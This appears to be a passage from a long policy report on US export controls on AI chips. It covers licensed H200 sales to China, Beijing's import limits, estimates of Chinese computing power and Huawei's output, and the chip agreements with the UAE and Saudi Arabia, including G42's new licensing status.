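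The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) that BIS approved 21 of the 54 applications, denied one, returned nine without a decision and was still reviewing 23. The returned applications included five from Nvidia to send more than 1.1 million chips to data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand that ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud used. None of the approved chips had shipped by May 11.

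ByteDance and Tencent each received approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000. In May, sources had told Reuters that each customer could buy up to 75,000 H200s (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). The figures are compatible because ByteDance and Tencent could each buy about 75,000 chips from Nvidia and a similar number from AMD (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). At 40 percent of peak speed, 75,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days, so a single company's allowance from Nvidia would be enough to train a very large model.

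More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, the former Biden administration official, called this "astonishing", according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). But only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the sales. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* explains that the Pentagon added the other three in February, withdrew them, and listed them again in June. Being on the list does not by itself make exports to a company illegal.

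#### Beijing's limits

Nvidia had planned to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026. On February 24, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any. In May, a Reuters source said Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. The first deliveries came by July 14, when BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress there had been "very few" (Quaggin 2026, South China Morning Post).

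Later that month, The Information reported that Beijing might let companies import fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. Beijing wanted them to use these for training and to prefer Chinese chips for running finished models.

Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000 in mainland China, or over $110,000 per chip including the rest of the server. That was about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US controls.

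#### The chips in Hong Kong

On November 5, 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. The report, which CNA republished as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, attributes the number to two unnamed people. One source said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

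This is consistent with the House committee's records, which describe the situation six months earlier. But Kessler's statement in July covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so if he was right, most of the 600,000 must have arrived in less than four months. They would also have needed US licenses, since the export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The number is possible, because the approvals published in November allow for up to 655,000 Nvidia chips, after subtracting about 225,000 AMD chips for ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi.

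Nvidia's accounts show far smaller sales. The company reported $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products in China for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. The Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not report H200 sales separately. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $16 billion. Nvidia may not have counted the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

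#### Nvidia's halt

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. It came during the scandal over Jensen Huang and the smuggling allegations, but Beijing's limits had already made the business uncertain.

Kress also said that Nvidia's sales forecast included no licensed Hopper products for China. That is only weak evidence that Nvidia will sell none, because in August it had also forecast no data center computing revenue from China and then made the $2.4 billion in sales.

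The January rule remains in force, so Nvidia could resume sales and AMD can still use its licenses. Congress may put the ban on more advanced chips into law through the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland reported on December 4 that the act was close to being added to the annual defense bill.

### The case for and against selling

The Trump administration argues that selling China older American chips, while withholding the newest ones, slows Chinese chipmakers. AI developers write and tune their software for particular chips, and moving from Nvidia's to Huawei's takes time and money. Each sale also takes a customer from a Chinese chipmaker, leaving it less revenue to spend on better designs. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that sales would discourage Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up.

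This strategy depends on Beijing letting the chips in freely, which it hasn't done. In December 2025, Chinese officials considered requiring companies to buy a set ratio of domestic chips with every H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Such a quota would let China use H200s where its own chips are weakest while guaranteeing its chipmakers a market. On the day BIS released the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that Sacks himself had said China was "rejecting" the H200. Beijing's resistance does suggest that it takes the risk of dependence seriously.

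Critics think the extra computing power matters more. They argue that Chinese factories make too few AI chips to meet demand, so imports would mostly add to domestic supply instead of replacing it. Khan, Burga and colleagues estimated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted H200 exports would cut this lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

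That forecast assumes unlimited sales, which the January rule does not allow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the important question was whether China would get a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. The approvals are closer to the low end but still substantial. The Institute for Progress estimated that one million H200s would give Chinese AI companies about four times as much computing power as all the AI chips China could make in 2026. Nvidia's revenue implies that deliveries in the latest quarter provided less than a tenth of the computing power of a million H200s.

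Critics also doubt that BIS can keep licensed chips away from the Chinese military. Khan expected BIS to struggle to enforce the limits on what Chinese cloud companies do for their customers. The House committee says some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible fronts for chip smuggling. If that is true, even licensed sales could supply the black market.

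## Do the controls work, and what do they cost?

The controls have probably left Chinese companies with much less computing power than they would otherwise have, but that doesn't guarantee weaker Chinese AI models or less military use. The effect on models is harder to measure, and there is almost no public evidence on whether the controls have reduced military use.

BIS justified the controls mainly on military grounds, but many supporters want to slow Chinese AI development in general. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the controls target the computing power that advanced AI needs, not semiconductors for their own sake. On that view, rising sales at a Chinese chipmaker don't mean the controls have failed if Chinese AI developers are still short of computing power.

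### Computing power

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These figures count chips by location, so China's share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes rented chips. Its estimate, which predates the H200 deliveries, is in H100-equivalents:

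| Source of computing power | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch had counted worldwide. A second ChinaTalk writer worked backward from the needs of China's AI models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two compared notes only after finishing, but both estimates are so uncertain that the match may be partly luck. Rented chips are the largest item in the first writer's total and also the least certain, because he or she had to guess how many deals remain undiscovered.

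Individual data centers differ even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger complex in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is still big enough for serious training. If its chips worked as one machine at 30 percent of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks.

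US export controls almost certainly account for a large part of the gap in AI chips between the US and China, though nobody has a good estimate of how large. Chinese companies have bought chips from smugglers, rented data centers in several countries, and paid about three times last year's price for H200 servers, which they would be unlikely to do if they could buy what they wanted. But other factors also contribute to the gap. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably buy fewer chips even in an open market. The Chinese government has also kept out chips that the US would allow.

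### Chip production in China

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. That was 28 percent of the market, compared with 34 percent for Nvidia, which shipped 678,000. These figures come from a report by the market research firm IDC, which Baptista and Pan described for Reuters in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

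Huawei trails Nvidia by much more in total computing power than in number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million worldwide, equivalent to 23 million H100s. At Huawei's average performance per chip in that estimate, its 572,000 chips equal about 336,000 H100s, which Nvidia would ship in less than six days at the forecast rate.

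Other Chinese companies add to the supply. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts that Chinese makers will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. DIGITIMES describes this as 136 percent growth, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese-made cards that year, so the two firms must be counting different products.

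The tightest limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the restriction took effect, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower type, which is adequate for processing a user's prompt but slows generating the answer. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding fast, but Epoch expects that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relies only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

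Chipmaking tools are the other constraint. SMIC, which manufactures for Huawei, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. It fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as TSMC does. Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but these are more often defective, which is probably why it made the dies in its newest chip about 40 percent smaller than those in the previous one.

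Epoch also considered an optimistic case in which China's memory production grows eighteenfold by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. According to RTTNews' *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026), Huawei has moved up the launch of its next chip by about six months, but memory would still limit how many it could make.

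These limits come from the controls on memory and tools, not those on AI chips. The United States could allow sales of finished chips to China and still block sales of the machines used to make them. But the tool controls make the chip controls much more effective, because they keep Chinese companies from making their own substitutes for the chips they cannot buy.

### The gap between models

In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. DeepSeek estimated that it was 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders, according to minutes of an investor meeting described in Swissinfo's *Fundador de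 DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha*.

Three months is probably the low end, because developers can tune their models for well-known tests and the calculation leaves out models that American companies have not released.

Without the controls, Chinese models might have caught up completely or moved ahead, so a small gap does not prove that the controls failed. A follower also needs less computing power than a leader, because it can use published methods and skip experiments that others have already tried. It can also train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Swissinfo notes that Anthropic has accused Chinese rivals of trying to copy its models' abilities, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned of sanctions for unauthorized distillation.

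CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* attributes DeepSeek's models to a mix of chips bought before the controls, restricted imports and smuggled hardware. If that is right, the gap is small partly because chips got through the controls, and it is weaker evidence of what a real shortage would do.

Chinese developers have also learned to train models with less computing power. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train, a quarter of the 10^26 threshold for the largest models. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them to process each piece of text. Moonshot has not disclosed how much training data it used, so Cunningham used a figure from another Chinese model, and the true number of operations could be quite different.

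The other model, LongCat 2.0, comes from the delivery company Meituan, which says it used more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham finds this plausible and estimates that training took about 10^25 operations and 33 days. LongCat performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

Relying on domestic chips mainly slows training rather than preventing it. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could train a model like K3 in about 49 days, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s could theoretically do it in five. The final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model. The rest goes to experiments, so a developer with slow chips can test fewer ideas.

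#### What comparison would settle it

Judging the controls requires comparing today's gap between American and Chinese AI companies with the gap that would exist without the controls, which nobody can observe. As a rough calculation, suppose the American leaders quadruple their computing power every year. If computing power alone determined progress, a company with a twentieth as much would be a little over two years behind. DeepSeek says it has been working with about a twentieth, yet puts itself 12 to 18 months behind. On these assumptions, better methods and copying have made up for part of the shortfall in computing power, but not all of it.

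The November 2026 rule could provide a better test of the controls. Some Chinese developers trained on rented chips abroad and others mostly on chips in China. If the first group falls behind the second over the next year or two, the loss of computing power is the likely reason. Researchers would need to know how much computing each developer used, and any licenses that BIS grants would make the comparison less reliable.

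Benchmarks also don't measure much of what computing power is used for. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the more important American advantage was total computing capacity. A company can use a modest cluster to build a model as good as a rival's best and still lack the chips to offer that model to hundreds of millions of people.

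### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, he called computing power the company's biggest constraint and said the main gap with the United States was in resources, not technical knowledge. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 20,000 H100s would need almost five months to perform 10^26 operations.

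DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). Huxiu, the Chinese news site that published it, warns that speech recognition software produced the text and that some numbers may be wrong. Liang was also raising money, which gave him a reason to emphasize what he could not yet afford.

Tencent's statements after the November rule are better evidence, because a listed company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. Its president, Martin Lau, said the rule would probably slow development of the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. But Tencent expected little damage to its cloud revenue. That business mainly runs finished models, for which it needs a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips.

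Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its plans for data centers abroad, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. CNA also cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress that chips rented abroad could make up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

### Military use

The Chinese armed forces don't publish how much AI computing they use, so outsiders can't compare the years before and after 2022. The little evidence available doesn't favor the controls. In January 2024, Reuters reported that tender documents showed Chinese military bodies buying small batches of restricted Nvidia chips.

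Many military uses need only a small number of chips. A unit that wants to analyze satellite images or plan supplies can download an open-weight model and run it on a few servers. It could also use Chinese chips, which government agencies are already adopting, according to IDC. Controls that make it hard to assemble 100,000 chips do very little to prevent these uses.

The controls may have more effect on the military indirectly. If the armed forces rely on civilian companies for their best models, anything that slows those companies also slows the military. To test this, analysts would need evidence that specific military projects were late or less capable for lack of chips, and only intelligence agencies are likely to have it.

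### Lost sales

While he ran Nvidia, Jensen Huang often complained that the controls had forced an American company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. Nvidia supplied 55 percent of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, and its share fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026. Huang put the share at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, but since very few H200s had arrived by July, the chips it counted were probably weaker ones, smuggled ones or both.

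Customers headquartered in China still accounted for $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent, of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended on July 26, 2026, according to Observer. That figure can include chips for data centers outside China, and some of those chips now need a license. At that quarter's pace, Huang's $50 billion would be about an eighth of Nvidia's annual revenue.

As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer, so sales elsewhere at least partly offset the lost sales in China. Memory is so scarce that, according to Epoch, even Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip. The cost of the controls will rise if supply catches up with demand and Nvidia has chips left over.

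### Designing out American parts

The controls could do more lasting damage to American companies if they help China build a chip industry that no longer needs those companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. DeepSeek optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chips and gave early access to Huawei but not to Nvidia or AMD. CXMT's shares rose almost 500 percent on their first day of trading, and ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company, according to Cunningham. Lau expects the November rule to speed up China's shift to domestic chips.

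Software is still a serious obstacle for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. The software may improve as more developers use the chips and report problems. Liang told investors that its poor reputation could change within a year, and that production capacity was the only real bottleneck.

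Beijing is also responsible for this shift. It wanted a domestic chip industry long before October 2022, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington allowed them. Looser controls would not have stopped the shift, but they would probably have slowed it, because Chinese developers still choose Nvidia for their most important training runs when they can.

### Strain with allies

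CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that controls can make buyers distrust American technology. Its main concern is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exported chips to verify their location. It draws a parallel with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry about American control over its software. It also cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, which led European and Asian companies to market alternatives.

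These comparisons show how distrust could spread, but CSIS does not name a buyer that has given up American AI chips because of the controls. It suggests that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit, but none of them sells nearly as many advanced AI chips as Nvidia. For now, allies unhappy with the controls have few other suppliers.

### The satellite precedent

Critics of the chip controls often cite what happened to the American satellite industry. In 1998, after allegations that Loral and Hughes had helped China improve its rockets, Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control list to the State Department's much stricter arms list. From 1999, American companies needed State Department approval to sell satellites even to NATO allies, and foreign satellites with controlled American parts fell under the same rules.

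The European manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space responded to American export controls on satellites by selling ones marketed as free of controlled American parts, including to Chinese customers. American companies' share of the world market fell from roughly two-thirds in the late 1990s to between 40 and 50 percent a decade later, depending on the estimate. China's rockets became more reliable despite the controls. In 2013 Congress allowed commercial satellites to return to the Commerce Department's list, and most did the following year, though the ban on sales to China remained.

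The satellite case is good evidence that export controls can lead customers to design products without American parts. But it probably overstates the controls' effect on sales, because demand for satellites also collapsed around 2000, when several satellite phone companies went bankrupt. It also differs from AI chips in an important way, because European companies could already build satellites about as good as American ones, whereas Huawei's total output this year is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

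The satellite rules also covered sales to every ally, while the chip controls don't restrict most allied buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule was closer to the satellite rules because it capped exports to countries such as Poland and Israel. The November 2026 license requirements for Malaysia and Brazil are also closer, since buyers there may choose other suppliers to avoid licensing delays. The satellite precedent will become much more relevant if Huawei can make enough chips to export in large numbers.

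### The case for stricter controls

Supporters of stricter rules reply that selling more chips to China wouldn't protect American companies for long. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei cannot take over Nvidia's markets because it cannot make enough chips. It also expects Beijing to create demand for Chinese chips whatever Washington does, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Beijing's treatment of the H20 and H200 supports that expectation.

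Supporters of the controls also argue that selling chips to China would give away the advantage the controls have created. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch's numbers are consistent with that. But CFR also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, which is hard to believe. A hundred times Huawei's output this year would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2026.

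Supporters of stricter rules can blame the loopholes for the small gap between models. ChinaTalk wants to require cloud providers to identify their customers, because the government cannot judge its policy without knowing who rents the chips. Memory may deserve even more attention. Epoch calculates that if Huawei could smuggle ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible, but a tenth of that amount would still roughly double Huawei's output.

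Much of the disagreement is about timing. Supporters of strict controls tend to expect the most important advances in AI within a few years, when Huawei will still be short of memory chips. In that case, even a temporary lead would justify losing a good deal of business. If those advances take until the mid-2030s, China will have had much longer to build its own chip industry, and the customers American companies lost will matter more.

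## What have the United States and the Gulf states agreed?

The United States has agreed to let the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia buy large numbers of its most advanced AI chips. In return, the two governments have promised to invest in the United States and protect American technology, and their leading AI companies have distanced themselves from Chinese suppliers. Neither government has published its full agreement, so the chip numbers come mostly from press reports. The UAE has gained the most, as its government, two Emirati companies and eight American companies have been able to receive AI chips in the UAE without a license since July 2026.

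### Microsoft and G42

The first assurances came with Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 in April 2024. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. The company had worked with Huawei and invested in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In January 2024, Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chair of the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. A month later, G42's investment fund announced it had sold its Chinese holdings.

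Microsoft took a minority stake in G42, Microsoft president Brad Smith joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its software on Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed an agreement that gives both governments security assurances, but they have described the agreement only in outline. G42 reportedly promised to remove Huawei equipment from its systems. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that if G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London. He also acknowledged that many details were still unsettled, including how to protect AI model weights.

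This arrangement made an American company partly responsible for policing its foreign partner. Microsoft had a strong reason to be vigilant, because it could have lost future export licenses after a serious breach, but it also had $1.5 billion invested in that partner. BIS kept its own oversight by licensing the chips. According to Microsoft, licenses issued under President Biden let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, or about 6,800 H100s by total processing performance (TPP).

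### The framework of May 2025

President Trump and the Emirati president announced a much larger deal in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, two days after BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The governments announced some of the terms, and journalists learned of others from drafts and officials:

| Subject | What the governments announced | What journalists reported |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with American companies operating data centers there | |
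| Number of chips | None given | Up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027 and possibly through 2030 (Reuters) |
| Who gets the chips | None given | A fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies (Reuters) |
| Investment in the United States | The UAE will build, finance or invest in US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE | Emirati investment must match the chips dollar for dollar (Bloomberg) |
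| Security | The UAE will bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and prevent diversion | |

Reuters based its numbers on a draft, and the final terms may differ. The draft numbers are consistent with the size of the campus. A recent Saudi project, described below, would use 84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 5-gigawatt campus could power about 1.6 million chips. The draft's 500,000 chips a year would total 1.5 million from 2025 through 2027.

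The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed the UAE far fewer. If the chips were B200s, 500,000 of them would have a combined TPP of 18 billion, about 23 times the rule's basic three-year cap for a country. G42's fifth alone would be 3.6 billion TPP a year, more than twice the highest cap a government could have negotiated. The rule also allowed large numbers of chips through validated data centers, but those had to meet published security standards.

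A company could satisfy the announced investment term by helping to pay for an American data center of the right size, while the reported term depends on the value of the chips. Money the UAE had already planned to spend could count toward either term, because in March 2025, two months before the framework, it had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In a later rule, BIS valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That figure almost certainly includes pledges, since the Commerce Department's own statistics have put existing investment in the tens of billions of dollars.

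### The first licenses

The announcement did not authorize any exports, and months passed before BIS approved large shipments. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had issued the first licenses under the framework, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, after the UAE presented plans for matching investment. The licenses covered American companies' projects in the UAE but not G42's. Microsoft later disclosed that it had received licenses in September to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100 chips to the UAE, nearly three times what it already had there.

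G42 received its approval on November 19, 2025, during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 GB300s to both G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. The GB300 combines Nvidia's B300 chips with a general-purpose processor. The wording leaves unclear whether the companies had to share this number, but Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* describes Humain as having approval for 35,000 of its own.

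Counting each GB300 as one B300, 35,000 GB300s have a TPP of 1.89 billion, equal to about 119,000 H100s. Each company was therefore allowed to buy more computing power than the AI Diffusion Rule's highest negotiated cap for a whole country. But the approvals are small compared with the companies' plans. At 3.1 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips would use about a ninth of the power of Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building on the Abu Dhabi campus with American partners, including Nvidia.

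### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's agreement resembles the Emirati one, but fewer of its terms are known. Trump and the crown prince announced investment deals in May 2025, and Nvidia said it would supply Humain with 18,000 GB300 chips as a first step. In November, the two governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. The White House said it would give Saudi Arabia access to American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence, but did not explain how.

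The most specific assurance comes from Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, who has reportedly promised that the company will not buy Huawei's equipment. This commitment is useful and fairly easy to check, since a data center full of Huawei servers would be hard to hide. But it does not bind the rest of the Saudi economy, and it would not stop Humain from having Chinese customers.

On the day of its approval, Humain spoke of buying 600,000 Nvidia chips. It later told Semafor that it expected to need 400,000 over four years. The 35,000 approved chips are less than a tenth of either number, so the company will need further approvals. In October 2026, it announced a new project with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and 84 megawatts, starting late that year with larger deployments from mid-2027. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*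 (2026), an unnamed US customer will use 50 of the 84 megawatts.

Saudi Arabia is still in Country Group D:4, so exporters need a license to send AI chips there. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) confirms that BIS presumes approval for D:4 countries. The license requirement is still useful to Washington because BIS can delay approval, attach conditions, or deny the license if Saudi Arabia breaks its promises.

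### The UAE's new status

BIS removed the UAE from group D:4 on July 10, 2026. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), also removed the country from D:3, which covers chemical and biological weapons concerns, and added it to A:5, a group of close export control partners. BIS's reasons included Emirati investment, the country's improved export controls and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February.

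Countries in A:5 receive the most favorable treatment in the EAR (Squire Patton Boggs, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, 2026). The UAE is an unusual member because it belongs to none of the four international groups through which governments coordinate controls on weapons technology. India, which joined A:5 in 2018, belongs to three of them.

Membership of A:5 would normally have ended the license requirement for AI chips altogether. BIS instead kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted particular recipients. It also gave some of them access to Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a license exception for many sensitive goods, including some military items:

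| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for AI chips? | Can use STA? |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | Yes |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No |
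| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS approves them | No, unless BIS approves them |

The exemption does not limit the number of chips. The rule describes license-free access as consistent with the May 2025 framework, but it does not include the reported limit of 500,000 chips a year or G42's reported share. If those limits still exist, they are in documents that neither government has published.

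A license is required unless the final recipient and "all end users" are on the approved list. It is unclear whether "end users" includes cloud customers. BIS has traditionally treated renting computing power as a service, which suggests that a company renting chips from G42 is not an end user of the chips. But when it issued the November 2026 rule, BIS used the term "remote end user" for a company that uses more than half of a data center's computing power. A supplier whose chips will mostly serve one unlisted tenant would be wise to ask BIS before relying on the exemption.

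Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS will consider the applicant's compliance record and US security and foreign policy interests. The process is faster than most export licensing, but it gives no formal role to the Departments of Defense and Energy. Approval also covers all later shipments, so officials make one decision instead of possibly dozens. BIS expects about 50 fewer license applications a year.

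#### Must G42 become an American company?

BIS says in its explanation of the rule that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply to keep their status. Under the regulation itself, which does not include this condition, the approval expires on that date unless BIS announces otherwise. The companies could therefore become American and still lose their access, or remain Emirati and keep it.

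BIS has not said what counts as a US company for this purpose. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control specialists had never seen such a condition and could not tell whether incorporating in an American state would be enough. The alternatives include selling a majority stake to American investors or putting the most sensitive parts of the business under a separate American board. Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about a sale.

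Washington may have wanted a date on which to reconsider the arrangement, leverage in talks about Emirati investment, or even a stake in G42, like the one it took in Intel. Neither of the first two would require a change of ownership, and the option to apply for renewal makes them more likely. A forced sale would also damage G42's business. G42 offers foreign governments "sovereign AI", computing that stays under their own legal and political control, but a US warrant could force an American owner to hand over customers' data wherever the servers were.

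### What the November rule preserved

In July 2026, BIS based the UAE's license requirement for the most powerful chips on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement, which was still in the regulations. When BIS repealed the worldwide requirement in November, it had to name the UAE separately to keep the country's license requirement, because the UAE's new country group would otherwise have exempted it.

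In practice, the result continues the July arrangement for the UAE, although Holland & Knight call it a new license requirement. Chips still need no license if everyone receiving them is on the approved list. A&O Shearman report a presumption of approval for other recipients. The five countries that BIS added in November get only case-by-case review, so an unlisted Emirati company has a better chance of approval than a similar one in Malaysia.

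The approved list does not exempt anyone from controls based on who will use the chips or for what. In July, BIS stated that approval does not override part 744 of the EAR, and it placed the new data center control in that part. The control applies to data centers "wherever located", BIS wrote in November. G42 can therefore receive 10,000 B300s without a license if it will use them for Emirati customers, but not if it plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. According to National Law Review, the parties cannot use license exceptions to avoid this control unless BIS specifically allows it.

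This safeguard closes the most obvious way for Chinese companies to benefit from the UAE's status. They can still rent computing power below the 12 million TPP threshold, and the safeguard depends on G42 knowing who its customers are.

### The security and reporting duties

The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it has not published, and said BIS would monitor compliance. Microsoft has said that its September 2025 licenses came with strict safeguards, and G42 says it keeps the chips in a compliance system it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. Outsiders can check little from these statements, which don't specify, for example, how often the companies must count their chips or whether American inspectors can enter without notice.

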